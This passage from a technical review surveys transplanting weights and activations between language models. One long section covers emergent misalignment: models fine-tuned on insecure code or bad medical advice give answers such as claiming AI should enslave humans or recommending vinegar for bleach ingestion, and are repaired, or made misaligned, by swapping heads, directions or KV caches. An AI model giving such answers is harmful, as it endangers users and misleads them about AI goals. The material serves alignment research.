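### One head from later in training

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) describes a much smaller transplant with much better controls. The donor and recipient are the same model at two points in its training. In the two-name task, the model should continue with the name that occurs once, not the one that occurs twice. Early in training, Pythia models get this systematically wrong. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, the 160-million-weight model prefers the correct name on only 32% of prompts, while guessing would give 50%. Its loss on ordinary text keeps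 falling during this period.

The researchers' explanation is that some heads already copy the repeated name into the prediction, while the head that will later suppress it hardly works yet. To find that head, they replaced each head's output in the finished model with its average, one head at a time, and selected the head whose replacement reduced performance the most. At the last token, this head gives 93% of its attention to the second mention of the repeated name in the finished 160M model, but less than 1% at step 2,000.

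They then copied this head's query, key, value and output weights into the same position in the early model. They changed nothing else, so the head's input came from the early model's own components. They measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name.

| Model | Early model | With one copied head | Finished model | Gap closed | Gap closed by eight random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
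| 160M | −0.753 | 0.849 | 3.790 | 35.3% | −4.7% |
| 410M | −0.702 | 1.876 | 3.093 | 67.9% | 10.7% |
| 1B | −0.543 | 0.984 | 3.226 | 40.5% | 5.9% |

With the copied head, the early models chose the correct name 69%, 89% and 81% of the time. The random control is a little too easy to beat, because Dahiya and Blondin drew only one random set of heads for each model and left out the twenty heads that most directly promote the correct name. But each random set contained eight heads, while the real transplant used only one.

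Another control rules out that the early head already produced the right output but too weakly. Multiplying its output by 16 raised the 160M model's accuracy only from 32% to 36%. Later training had changed what the head does, and copying the weights transferred that change.

The mechanism involves more than one head. At 410M, the transplant closed 88.1% of the gap when it also included the eight heads that contribute most to the correct name. Removing the suppressing head gives a similar result. The finished 160M model loses 2.66 of its 3.79 points of logit difference but still picks the correct name 78% of the time, and the 1B model does so 99% of the time.

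This experiment supports the first half of the claim better than the Phi results do, because the researchers used an explanation of the error to identify the head before copying it. It also suggests that the early and late models share some coordinates, since the head could use the early model's residual stream despite having trained for about 141,000 more steps. The parts of the stream that this head reads and writes must have had roughly their final meaning after the first 1,000 or 2,000 steps.

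### Two routes to a new fact

Copying a head for a whole run doesn't show at which tokens the head has its effect. *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction* (Nief, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) solves this with dynamic weight grafting, in which a model uses the fine-tuned weights while it processes some tokens and the pretrained weights for the others. Later tokens can still attend to what the fine-tuned weights computed earlier. A graft changes only what the chosen component adds to the residual stream, whereas patching an activation there overwrites everything that earlier layers added.

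The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3, Gemma, Pythia-2.8B and GPT2-XL on invented facts about which actors had appeared together in a film. Each test prompt names one actor and stops just before the co-star's name. The researchers counted a model as correct if the first token of that name was among its five most likely next tokens, partly because a grafted model often ranked a common word such as "the" first.

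Using the fine-tuned weights only on the first actor's name and the last token restored all or nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Using them everywhere except those two places gave accuracy close to zero. The fact about the co-star can therefore enter the computation in two ways. In enrichment, the model adds information about the co-star while it processes the first actor's name, and pretrained mechanisms use it later. In recall, the model adds nothing while it processes the name and retrieves the fact at the last token.

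One route alone is sometimes enough to produce the correct answer. With recall alone, Gemma reached 53% accuracy, compared with 100% for the fully fine-tuned model. With enrichment alone, GPT2-XL reached 28%. Recall was much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in the two older models. As with backup heads, one route can mask the effect of disabling the other.

A model that learns "A starred with B" usually can't recall the fact when the names are reversed. Nief and colleagues used this known weakness to find which components perform recall. They trained one model on a single order of the names and another on both orders, so that both knew the same kind of sentence but only the second knew the reversed facts. They then copied weights from the second model into the first at the last token, in the last quarter of the layers. Copying the MLPs and the attention output matrices, which write the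 heads' results into the residual stream, recovered most of the missing accuracy in Gemma and Llama 3. Leaving out the output matrices cut accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama 3, more than the researchers had expected.

They then combined weights from three models. The pretrained model was the base, the attention weights came from a model trained on the same kind of sentence about other films, and the output matrices and MLPs at the last token came from the model trained on the facts. This combination reached 63% in Gemma and 34% in Llama 3. Fine-tuning had therefore partly taught the models how to handle the sentence, and that part could come from a model that had not been trained on the facts.

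The training sentences followed a few templates, and fine-tuning made these fairly small models forget other things. When the researchers trained more gently and mixed in ordinary text, each route worked less well on its own. Pythia and GPT2-XL also appear to use other tokens in ways the study did not investigate further.

### Components that hold a change and components that pass it on

The score that Yoon and colleagues used can't distinguish a matrix that training has changed from one that only receives new input. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. The researchers used base and instruction-tuned versions of three Llama models, and instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in capitals or avoiding commas.

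They first needed a measure of whether a model had taken in the instruction. For this they computed a direction in the tuned model from prompts with and without the instruction, at the layer where steering worked best. Let F be the cosine similarity between a model's residual stream and this direction. They then copied the weights of a single component c, either one attention head or one MLP neuron, from the tuned model into the base model:

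effect of c = (F of base with c's tuned weights − F of base) / (F of tuned − F of base)

This is the recovery formula applied to an internal direction instead of test scores. For comparison, they also copied each component's activation from the tuned model on the same prompt.

On the capitals instruction, copying activations identified attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights identified mostly neurons in the early layers. Disabling a few of the heads badly damaged the tuned model's behaviour, but copying their tuned weights into the base model reproduced little of that behaviour. Disabling the early neurons did even more damage, and copying their tuned weights reproduced much more of the behaviour. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons hold the change, the middle heads gather it and pass it on, and later neurons turn it into text.

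They checked this by working backwards from the 20 most important heads to find the neurons whose changed weights best supplied each head. For the capitals instruction in Llama-3.2-3B, the neurons behind the best-matching head overlapped by 78% with the list from weight copying, and the average over all 20 heads was 51%. The average across the six instructions was 35%.

These results suggest that the attention layers in the Gemma transplants may only have been passing on what changed neurons had sent them. Yoon and colleagues had ranked Gemma's matrices by differences in activations, found that the top eight were all in attention layers, and took this to mean that instruction tuning works through attention. Sun and colleagues also copied the top 5% of components into their base models, which restored a substantial part of the ability to follow instructions. Components chosen by their weights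 always did better than those chosen by their activations, so ranking components by what their weights contribute should work better for moving a behaviour.

Testing every neuron in Llama-2-13B exactly, one at a time, would take about 20 days on the researchers' three graphics cards. A gradient-based estimate takes 28 seconds, but its top 1,000 neurons include only 49% of those on the list from exact testing. In the 3B model, they include 80%.

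The method also depends on having a good direction, and Sun and colleagues found usable ones for only six of the instructions in their benchmark. A component that helps the model follow an instruction without moving it along that direction would score zero. To test the scores without relying on the direction, they used them to merge fine-tuned models, letting each model contribute most to the components where its own changes mattered. The merged models had the best average over six benchmarks in three of four combinations. Merging a code model with an instruction model gave an average of 37.75, compared with 34.53 for the best rival method.

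### Adding everything that fine-tuning changed

Developers who only want the behaviour can skip the search for components. They subtract a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version and add the whole difference to another model:

new model = recipient + α × (fine-tuned donor − base donor)

The number α scales the added difference and is often 1. Adding the difference preserves what the recipient had learned in that matrix, which overwriting would discard. According to *GIFT* (2026), researchers first used such differences in 2024 to give instruction-following to models that others had adapted to a new language or subject, and in 2025 began to transfer them from one version of a model to the next.

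In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) added the difference in weights between Llama 3.0 8B and its instruction-tuned version to the Llama 3.1 8B base model. The base model's score on an instruction-following test rose from 36.4 to 83.3, slightly above the 80.5 of Llama 3.1's own instruction-tuned version. Its score on competition mathematics rose from 19.3 to 29.9, which is about the level of the tuned Llama 3.0 (28.8) and far below the tuned Llama 3.1 (50.3). Adding the Llama 3.1 difference to the Llama 3.0 base model raised its mathematics score from 17.3 to 44.7. The gain in mathematics evidently depended mostly on which difference was added, not on which base model received it.

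To find the limits of the method, Lin and colleagues then took five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B, fine-tuned each on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, and added each resulting change in weights to every other checkpoint. Checkpoints 1 to 3 come from the first stage of pretraining, on general web text. Checkpoints 4 and 5 come from a short second stage with better web text and more specialised material, including mathematics. The numbers are accuracies on grade-school word problems.

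| Recipient | Unchanged | + diff. from 1 | + diff. from 2 | + diff. from 3 | + diff. from 4 | + diff. from 5 | Fine-tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (300,000 steps) | 13.2 | | 19.0 | 14.3 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 45.1 |
| 2 (600,000 steps) | 19.4 | 26.6 | | 25.0 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 50.7 |
| 3 (929,000 steps) | 24.4 | 32.0 | 39.8 | | 22.6 | 24.0 | 60.4 |
| 4 (second stage, 6,000 steps) | 64.5 | 27.5 | 25.9 | 68.6 | | 72.9 | 75.7 |
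| 5 (second stage, 12,000 steps) | 65.5 | 19.6 | 17.3 | 70.3 | 77.1 | | 75.5 |

Adding checkpoint 4's fine-tuning weight difference to checkpoint 5 works better than fine-tuning checkpoint 5 directly. Adding checkpoint 2's difference instead lowers checkpoint 5's score from 65.5% to 17.3%, which is below what checkpoint 2 scored before any fine-tuning. Transferring differences among the first three checkpoints improves their scores, but much less than direct fine-tuning does.

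Lin and colleagues conclude that the recipient must already be fairly capable and that donor and recipient must be close, meaning that their weights can be blended without a loss barrier. Closeness can't be the full explanation, because checkpoint 3's fine-tuning difference helps checkpoint 4 while checkpoint 4's slightly harms checkpoint 3, and the distance is the same in both directions. Perhaps checkpoint 4 had already learned much of its mathematics in the second stage, so its fine-tuning difference contained little that checkpoint 3 could use. The number of training steps between checkpoints is also a poor predictor of whether a transfer will help. Checkpoints 1 and 2 help each other although they are 300,000 steps apart, whereas checkpoints 3 and 4 are only 6,000 steps apart.

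In other cases, weight differences from fine-tuning have remained useful despite much larger changes to the recipient. Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights*, studied diffusion language models, which fill in masked words throughout a text in repeated passes instead of writing from left to right. Developers often make these models by retraining an ordinary language model, as they did to turn Qwen2.5-7B into Dream-7B. The researchers fine-tuned both models on the same 100,000 mathematics examples and added the resulting change in Qwen's weights to Dream. This gave Dream much of the improvement it got from its own fine-tuning. A second pair of models, trained on code, gave a similar result.

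They also added the difference between Qwen2.5-7B and its publicly released instruction-tuned version, which raised Dream's score on 500 mathematics problems by 19.4 points. Unlike Yoon and colleagues, they set the strength on one benchmark and kept it fixed for the others. On those other benchmarks, Dream and two diffusion models for code gained an average of 4.8 points.

The two fine-tuning differences were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.009 for mathematics and 0.016 for code. But when Qin and colleagues added each to Dream, the resulting changes in the last layer's activations were much more alike, and clearly more alike than with a random difference of the same size. In a model with billions of weights, many different weight changes can produce nearly the same change in behaviour.

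This makes it hard to tell in advance whether a transfer will work. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) proposes a possible indicator, the cosine between the differences that distillation produces in the two models. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher. Transfer from the base model was more reliable for two instruction-tuned models whose differences had a cosine of 0.73 with the base model's than for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the cosine was 0.30. This correlation is based on three models, and *Thinking at the Right Size* describes the question as open. The Dream result shows that a transfer can succeed with a cosine near zero, so a low value is at most a warning.

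This method works in practice, but it transfers a skill without identifying the mechanism behind it. The transferred difference can include a change to every weight in the model. A good score afterwards shows that changes from fine-tuning one model can still work in a related model, but not which of those changes mattered.

### Parts from an unrelated model

Adding a weight difference from one model to another mostly fails when the two were pretrained separately. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) describes tests on image models and on T5, a family of language models, and concludes that the difference must first be mapped into the recipient's coordinates. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) instead proposes calculating the recipient's gradients on the new task and keeping only the entries of the difference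 whose signs match the direction that would lower the recipient's loss. Like training, this method needs examples of the task.

In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) copied whole blocks (one layer's attention and MLP) between models that shared only an architecture and a tokenizer. The donor was trained on children's stories, and the four recipients were trained on Python, C, assembly language and machine code. Each model's score is a correlation that measures how well its activations predict the brain responses of people reading sentences, not how skilled it is at language. Models trained on stories predicted the responses better than models trained on code, which did about as well as untrained models.

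Copying a single block, or only the embeddings, had almost no effect. Parra examined 360 combinations of recipient, copied part and layer at which to read the activations. Only two differed significantly from the unmodified recipient. Both were in the machine-code model, where one was better and the other worse.

Parra points out that the experiment can't rule out that a single block contains what makes the story model different, because a copied block receives its input in the recipient's coordinates, scaled by the recipient's normalisation. A block that works in its own model can therefore fail in another, like the neuron that worked in one small network but spoiled another because the two had ordered their neurons differently.

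In a further test that supports this explanation, Parra copied all twelve blocks at once but kept the recipient's embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the start. The blocks had trained together, so only their first input was unfamiliar. Three of the recipients still scored about 0.07, compared with 0.114 for the donor, and the assembly model fell to −0.01. When Parra also copied the story model's embeddings, the first four blocks were enough to bring every recipient up to the donor's level, although the layers after them still came from the code model. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so what the first four blocks wrote there may have remained readable in later layers. Parra suggests that training a small map between the two models might let the blocks work without their own embeddings, but the study did not include one.

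## Repairing misaligned models with attention heads from their base

Researchers can transplant activations as well as weights. Prakash and colleagues, for example, transplanted some of Goat-7B's activations into Llama-7B. In two experiments from 2026, researchers transplanted activations from the base model to undo a side effect of fine-tuning.

### Models trained on bad advice

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly on many subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no explanation. Afterwards, 20% of the model's answers to a set of questions unrelated to code were misaligned, for example claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave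 no misaligned answers. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the user in each example had asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching purposes. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the assistant's apparent intent matters as well as the content of its answers.

Many later experiments use smaller open models. In 2025, Turner and colleagues published *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a collection of deliberately misaligned models for other researchers to study. The training data contains bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations for extreme sports. One piece of medical advice, addressed to a parent, is to give vinegar to a child who may have swallowed bleach. After training on these datasets, models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in chat models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights.

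The topic of the bad advice seems to matter little. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports broad misalignment from wrong answers in eight areas, including law, car maintenance and mathematics, and slightly more from subtle errors than from obvious ones.

It is easy to misjudge how well a repair has worked. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, mostly because the good and bad answers differed in length. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly push models into misalignment and back.

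### Five heads in a small model

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with LoRA once on each of the three kinds of bad advice. Their base was an instruct model, so it had already learned to follow instructions and answer safely.

They first computed a misalignment direction for each fine-tuned model from 50 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. They chose layer 23 of 36, where fine-tuning had moved the activations far along this direction in all three models. Steering with the direction at that layer made the models more misaligned. In the medical model, for example, misaligned answers rose from 12 to 17 out of 20.

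Next they ranked the 368 attention heads in the earlier layers. For each head, they put its output from the fine-tuned model into the base model and measured how far this moved the base model along the direction v, at the last token of the question:

effect of a head = cos(base with the head's fine-tuned output, v) − cos(base, v)

Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were among the top five in all three models. All the top-five heads were in layers 17 to 22, which have 96 heads in total. If each model's top five were picked at random from those 96, the chance that all three would share even one head would be less than 2%.

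To repair each fine-tuned model, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of its top five heads with the outputs of the same heads in the base model. The fine-tuned model then answered nine questions 16 times each, and another language model judged the answers. The table gives the share of answers that were both coherent and misaligned.

| Fine-tuned on | Unmodified | Top five heads from the base | Five random heads from the base |
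|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The last column shows the average for ten random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads per layer as the chosen set. In every model, the chosen heads did better than each of the ten random sets. The number of coherent answers rose in all three models, so the repair did not work by making them incoherent.

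The main weakness is that the test used only nine questions. Each percentage comes from 144 answers, 16 per question, and 16 answers to one question are much less informative than answers to 16 different questions. Haseeb and Tahir allow for this by resampling whole questions, which gives wide intervals. For the medical model, the advantage over random heads could be anywhere from 1.7 to 20.2 percentage points. The nine questions also provoked more misalignment than a larger set of 168, on which the unmodified models gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time.

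The ranking does seem to say something about how well the repair will work. On ten validation questions, moving the five heads' outputs into the base model took it part of the way to the fine-tuned model's position along the direction:

- medical: 0.0164 / 0.0761 = 22%
- financial: 0.0420 / 0.0867 = 48%
- sports: 0.0380 / 0.0731 = 52%

The medical heads, which shifted the base model least, also gave the weakest repair. But Haseeb and Tahir did not have the base model write answers with these five heads in place, so we don't know whether they would make it misaligned.

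### Exchanging heads between misaligned models

If the three shared heads do the same job in each fine-tuned model, one model's outputs should be able to stand in for another's. To test this, Haseeb and Tahir measured each model's preference for a misaligned answer over an aligned one, using fixed answers to the nine test questions:

preference = average log-probability per token of the misaligned answer − the same average for the aligned answer

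The financial model had an average preference of 0.013. With base outputs in the three heads, this fell to −0.107, and with the medical model's outputs it was −0.037. The medical heads therefore restored a little over half of what the base heads had removed:

(−0.037 − (−0.107)) / (0.013 − (−0.107)) = 0.070 / 0.120 ≈ 0.58

Haseeb and Tahir report 0.59 because they calculated the ratio for each question and then averaged the ratios. They left out one question on which the base heads made almost no difference, and the other eight ratios ranged from 0.29 to 1.21. The averages for the other five donor-recipient pairs were between 0.83 and 1.19, so the heads are largely interchangeable by this measure.

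A high ratio shows that the donor's heads push in the same direction as the recipient's own, but that direction may not be towards misalignment. On one question, replacing the heads' outputs with the base model's made all three models favour the misaligned answer more, yet the ratios were still positive. The medical model wrote all the fixed answers, which may bias the results in its favour. All three fine-tuning runs used the same random seed, so it is unknown whether the same heads would be identified with a different one.

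### Seventeen heads in larger models

In August 2026, another researcher tried a larger repair on two models from Turner and colleagues' collection, versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on bad medical advice. This researcher looked for parts that changed the model's answers, whereas Haseeb and Tahir had looked for heads that moved the model along a direction.

The candidates in Qwen were its 784 attention heads and 224 slices of its MLP layers, each with 2,368 neurons. The search had four steps:

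1. Rank all 1,008 units by how much the LoRA had changed their weights, and keep the top 200.
2. Give each unit its base activations, one at a time, and measure how far this moves the model towards the safe option on multiple-choice medical questions. Keep those with an unusually large effect.
3. Check the remaining units on school science questions, to catch any that work by damaging the model in general.
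4. Add the best units one by one, keeping each only if the medical score improves and the science score does not fall too far.

The search ended with 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19 and no MLP slices. The researcher then compared several treatments on 36 new medical questions. A language model judged the written answers, which were not labeled by treatment.

| Model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
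|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned, 17 heads from the base | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned, three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Fine-tuned, misalignment direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Fine-tuned, instruction to be safe | 10 | 3 | 23 |

Recovery is (27 − 3) / (30 − 3), or 89%. With the 17 heads replaced, the model based the medicine dose on the child's weight, whereas the fine-tuned model had recommended a flat 500 mg. Adding three safe examples to the prompt came surprisingly close to this result without access to the model's internals, but left nine answers unsafe.

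The same search on Llama at first stopped after five units and hardly helped, because the limit on the science score that suited Qwen was too strict for Llama. After trying 13 settings, the researcher found a set of 14 units that raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, closing 76% of the gap to the 24 that Llama's base model gave. Choosing among 13 settings can exaggerate a result, but the researcher chose using a different, smaller test, where safe answers rose only from 5 to 7 out of 12.

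The judged answers lack the random-unit control that Haseeb and Tahir had, because the researcher tested random units only on multiple-choice questions. In that test, 17 random units in Qwen raised the score of the safe option relative to the unsafe one by 1.5 logits, compared with 8.0 for the chosen heads. The chosen heads also raised the score on unrelated science questions by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random units. So part of the medical gain may come from a general effect on how the model answers multiple-choice questions.

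### Adding misalignment to the base model

The researcher also tried to make the base model misaligned, using a direction instead of attention heads. The direction was the average difference between the activations of the two versions of Qwen on the same medical prompts. The researcher removed it from the fine-tuned model, added it to the base model, and had both models answer 15 questions.

| Model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
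|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Base, direction added | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Base, random direction added | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Fine-tuned, direction removed | 6 | 4 | 5 |

On multiple-choice questions, adding the direction eliminated the base model's preference for the safe option, lowering it from 25.1 logits to −0.2. A random direction of the same size lowered it only to 19.9. The effect on written answers was less clear. The model was still safe on 9 questions out of 15, compared with 12 for the random direction, and if the two directions had the same effect, a difference of three or more answers would occur by chance about four times in ten. Increasing the size of the direction did not help, because a random direction of that size also destroyed the score.

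These results only partly support the conclusion that misalignment is easy to remove and hard to install. Removing the direction from the fine-tuned model increased its safe answers by five, and adding it to the base model reduced that model's safe answers by five. But removal eliminated seven unsafe answers, while addition produced only two. General disturbance probably explains some of the base model's five lost safe answers, since adding a random direction reduced safe answers by two. The written answers include no random control for removal.

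The larger gap, between a repair that nearly worked and an installation that barely did, comes from two different interventions. The repair moved 17 heads, while the installation added one direction. Nobody put the fine-tuned outputs of those 17 heads into the base model, which would show whether the heads can cause misalignment as well as repair it.

### Whether the old behaviour is still there

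The researcher attributes the gap to LoRA leaving the original weights frozen. The safe behaviour is then still present but overridden, and a repair only has to restore its influence. An installation has no existing behaviour to restore, and if fine-tuning only rearranged what the model already had, there is no compact new part to transplant.

If LoRA models are easier to repair, the likely reason is that the difference between their old and new weight matrices is small or has low rank. Freezing the old weights can't explain this by itself, because a fully fine-tuned matrix also equals the old matrix plus a difference, and the LoRA model never runs on the old matrix alone.

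One piece of evidence for the explanation is that the units whose weights changed most were not the ones that most influenced behaviour. The rank correlation between the two lists was −0.167, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. But this would also happen if fine-tuning had built something new in one place and unchanged heads passed its output on, much as Sun and colleagues found in instruction-tuned models. Haseeb and Tahir likewise point out that a head's output reflects everything computed before it, so replacing the output doesn't show that the head itself changed.

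The correlation is also hard to interpret because the account of the experiment describes the adapter as a LoRA on only the MLPs' output matrices. If so, no head's weights changed, and the 200 most-changed units would all have been MLP slices. But the search ended with heads, so either the adapter also changed some attention weights or the first filter worked differently.

The other evidence comes from a crosscoder, a network trained to describe the activations of both models with one shared list of features. It found no feature that belonged to the fine-tuned model alone. The closest candidate responded to the markers that separate turns in a chat, and only 1 of 36 answers was safe after a repair using it. This is weak evidence, because a crosscoder may miss the relevant feature.

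*KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) provides a better test because it moved the same kind of activation in both directions. For each token, a model stores the keys that its attention heads use to compare that token with later ones, and the values that the heads pass on. In a standard transformer, earlier tokens can influence later ones only through this store, called the KV cache. Loos and Eberle trained three models on 12 tasks with LoRA, including the three kinds of bad advice, and then had one version of each model write answers using the other version's cache.

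For Qwen2.5-7B and medical advice, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time and the base model never did. With the fine-tuned model's cache, the base model gave them 4.8% of the time, so installation recovered two thirds of the effect, although the effect was small to begin with. The transplant was also far larger than a direction or a few heads, because the fine-tuned model supplied the keys and values for every token, including the answer tokens as they were generated.

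Swapping in the base model's cache mostly removed misalignment from the fine-tuned models, which is consistent with the repairs that used attention heads. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a similar repair of a model that gave misaligned answers about 32% of the time despite a training method meant to prevent this. When the researchers made the activations in the earlier layers more like the base model's, the later layers seemed less able to bring the misalignment back. They call this evidence weak but consistent.

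Loos and Eberle also found the gap between repair and installation, and were able to close it. In Qwen, they first moved the cache for every prompt token except the last. The base model's cache repaired the fine-tuned model, but the fine-tuned model's cache did not make the base model misaligned. Including the last token, which belongs to the fixed text around the user's message, made a large difference. Much of the effect came from tokens in this fixed text and in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a chat. These tokens are identical in every training example, so fine-tuning may write the behaviour there.

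Installing a behaviour can also be easier than removing it. Loos and Eberle trained Llama to reason step by step even when told not to. The fine-tuned model's cache was enough to produce this behaviour in the base model, which already did it some of the time, but the base model's cache did not stop it in the fine-tuned model. With full fine-tuning or higher learning rates, habits such as always answering in German moved towards the same pattern. The August researcher was therefore right to doubt that repairs would work as well on fully fine-tuned models.

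The idea that fine-tuning relies on parts the base model already has is on firmer ground. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tested it by removing weights before fine-tuning. They took bad answers from a model already fine-tuned on one subject and estimated how much harder each would become to produce if a given weight were zero:

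change in loss ≈ −(weight × gradient of the loss with respect to that weight)

Before fine-tuning the models, Orgad and colleagues deleted the weights that most supported the bad answers, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. The models still learned the narrow behaviour but showed less misalignment on other subjects. In most cases, deleting weights found with one subject also reduced the misalignment caused by training on another. As with a repair, this shows that the weights are necessary but not that they are sufficient, as Orgad and colleagues say.

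But if the base model already contains the parts, it should be possible to install misalignment with a fairly small signal that activates them. Loos and Eberle suggest that LoRA may work like steering written into the prompt's activations, and at least one other experiment has installed misalignment through a subspace of the activations. The failure in August may mean only that an average difference over medical prompts was the wrong signal.

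### Whether the heads carry anything of their own

An attention head can be necessary for a behaviour without containing anything that would produce it elsewhere. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows this in three models with seven to eight billion weights each, using simple problems such as adding and subtracting clock times.

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, disabling five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 on problems about times, and by at most 0.486 on any other kind of problem. A simple classifier could identify the kind of problem from the heads' activations. After Quirke disabled the most important of the five heads, restoring its normal output at the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage. By the usual standards, the head looks like part of a mechanism for calculating with times.

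Quirke then moved the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. If the head carried the instruction to add, the model should have switched to addition. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, but an activation from another subtraction prompt, which should not have changed the operation, produced a larger rise of 1.338. The head evidently carried general information about its prompt, which the model needed to work normally.

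Quirke ran the full test on about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and none gave a clean transfer. This doesn't prove the heads have nothing to transfer, because the method can fail even with a known task direction. Adding one raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but the same direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else.

Both head repairs resemble the step that reversed 82% of the damage, because the recipient gets back the output its own ancestor would have produced for the same text. Such a repair can succeed even if the heads contain no general rule for giving safe advice, just as the clock head contained no rule for adding. Exchanging heads between misaligned models is a slightly stronger test because the donor had different training, but the donor and recipient still processed the same text. A stricter test would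 take the heads' outputs from one question and use them on another.

This matters less to someone who only wants a safer model. The repairs worked on questions that were not used to choose the heads, and the heads don't need to be portable between prompts if the base model can be run on each prompt too. However, both models then have to run for every answer. The August researcher suggests writing the repair into the weights instead, but has not built this. If the heads are only passing on changes made elsewhere, copying their weights from the base would not be enough.

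### Whether the heads are specific to misalignment

The three shared heads might also matter for nearly everything the model does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares circuits for six tasks, from addition to science questions, in five models. With the attribution method Wang and colleagues used, the circuits for two different tasks shared an average of 56% of their combined components. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points.

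Individual neurons were much more specific to a task than whole heads and MLP layers were. Removing a task's own neurons lowered performance by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's. But the neurons that mattered varied from one example to the next, while the heads and MLP layers were more stable. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for an example belonged to the common set for its task.

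This weakens the argument from the three shared heads. Three models trained on different kinds of bad advice may share them because any fine-tuning that changes the tone or content of answers would act through the same heads. Random heads are not a sufficient control for this, since most matter little for anything. A better control would be five heads that matter just as much for some other behaviour. Haseeb and Tahir made two small, related checks. Replacing the medical model's five heads hardly changed the preferences of a model trained on good medical advice, and the repair did not change more than one of 30 answers in a mathematics test in any of the models.

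The objection is also weaker for heads than for MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were MLP layers, and three were heads. One of those heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, a behavior that is common in language models and has little to do with any particular task.

The August experiments also contain a direct example of the problem. The same researcher had searched a chat model for units that make it agree with the user too readily. The three with the largest effect were attention heads in the first layer. Disabling each one separately did not hurt the model's performance on science questions, but its score for agreeableness, a trait the researcher had not meant to change, fell from 99% to 51%, 57% and 82%.

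## Swapping the late layers of a base model and its fine-tuned versions

Fine-tuning seems to change the top layers of a model most. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their fine-tuned versions and found that the attention weights changed most in the top layers. Each pair's activations stayed similar through most of the layers, then diverged sharply near the end.

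This makes the late layers an obvious thing to transplant, but they depend on the earlier layers' output, as the attention heads in the misaligned models do. Comparing weights or activations can't show whether a change in the late layers is useful by itself or needs input that only the fine-tuned early layers produce. The layers that change most also aren't always the best ones to train. OLMo2-7B solved 37.5% of a set of school mathematics problems when Zhao and colleagues trained only its middle layers, and 28% when they trained all its layers.

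### Four combinations of early and late layers

*Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) separates the two cases by cutting a base model and its fine-tuned version at the same depth, about 60% of the way up. In Llama-3.1-8B, this leaves 19 early layers and 13 late ones. The early layers turn a prompt into a state (the residual stream at every token), and the late layers turn that state into a prediction. Either model's late layers can take either model's state, so there are four combinations, two of which are the unmodified models.

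The test also needs a prediction on which the models differ. Zhou gives both models the same prompt and lets each choose its most likely next token until they first disagree. Up to that point the text is identical. The margin Y measures how far a combination favours the fine-tuned model's choice:

Y(early, late) = logit of the fine-tuned model's token − logit of the base model's token

The effect of the new late layers is the change in this margin when they replace the base model's late layers. It has two values, one for each state:

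effect after base state = Y(base, tuned) − Y(base, base)

effect after tuned state = Y(tuned, tuned) − Y(tuned, base)

interaction = effect after tuned state − effect after base state

If the interaction is near zero, the new late layers have about as much effect on the base model's state as on the tuned model's, and should transplant well. If it is positive, they have less effect on the base state. If it is negative, they have more, which can happen if the tuned early layers already produce most of the change and leave the late layers little to add. Heimersheim and Nanda's example of a component that needs both of its inputs would give a positive interaction, and their example of one for which either input is enough would give a negative one.

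### A mathematics model and five instruction-tuned ones

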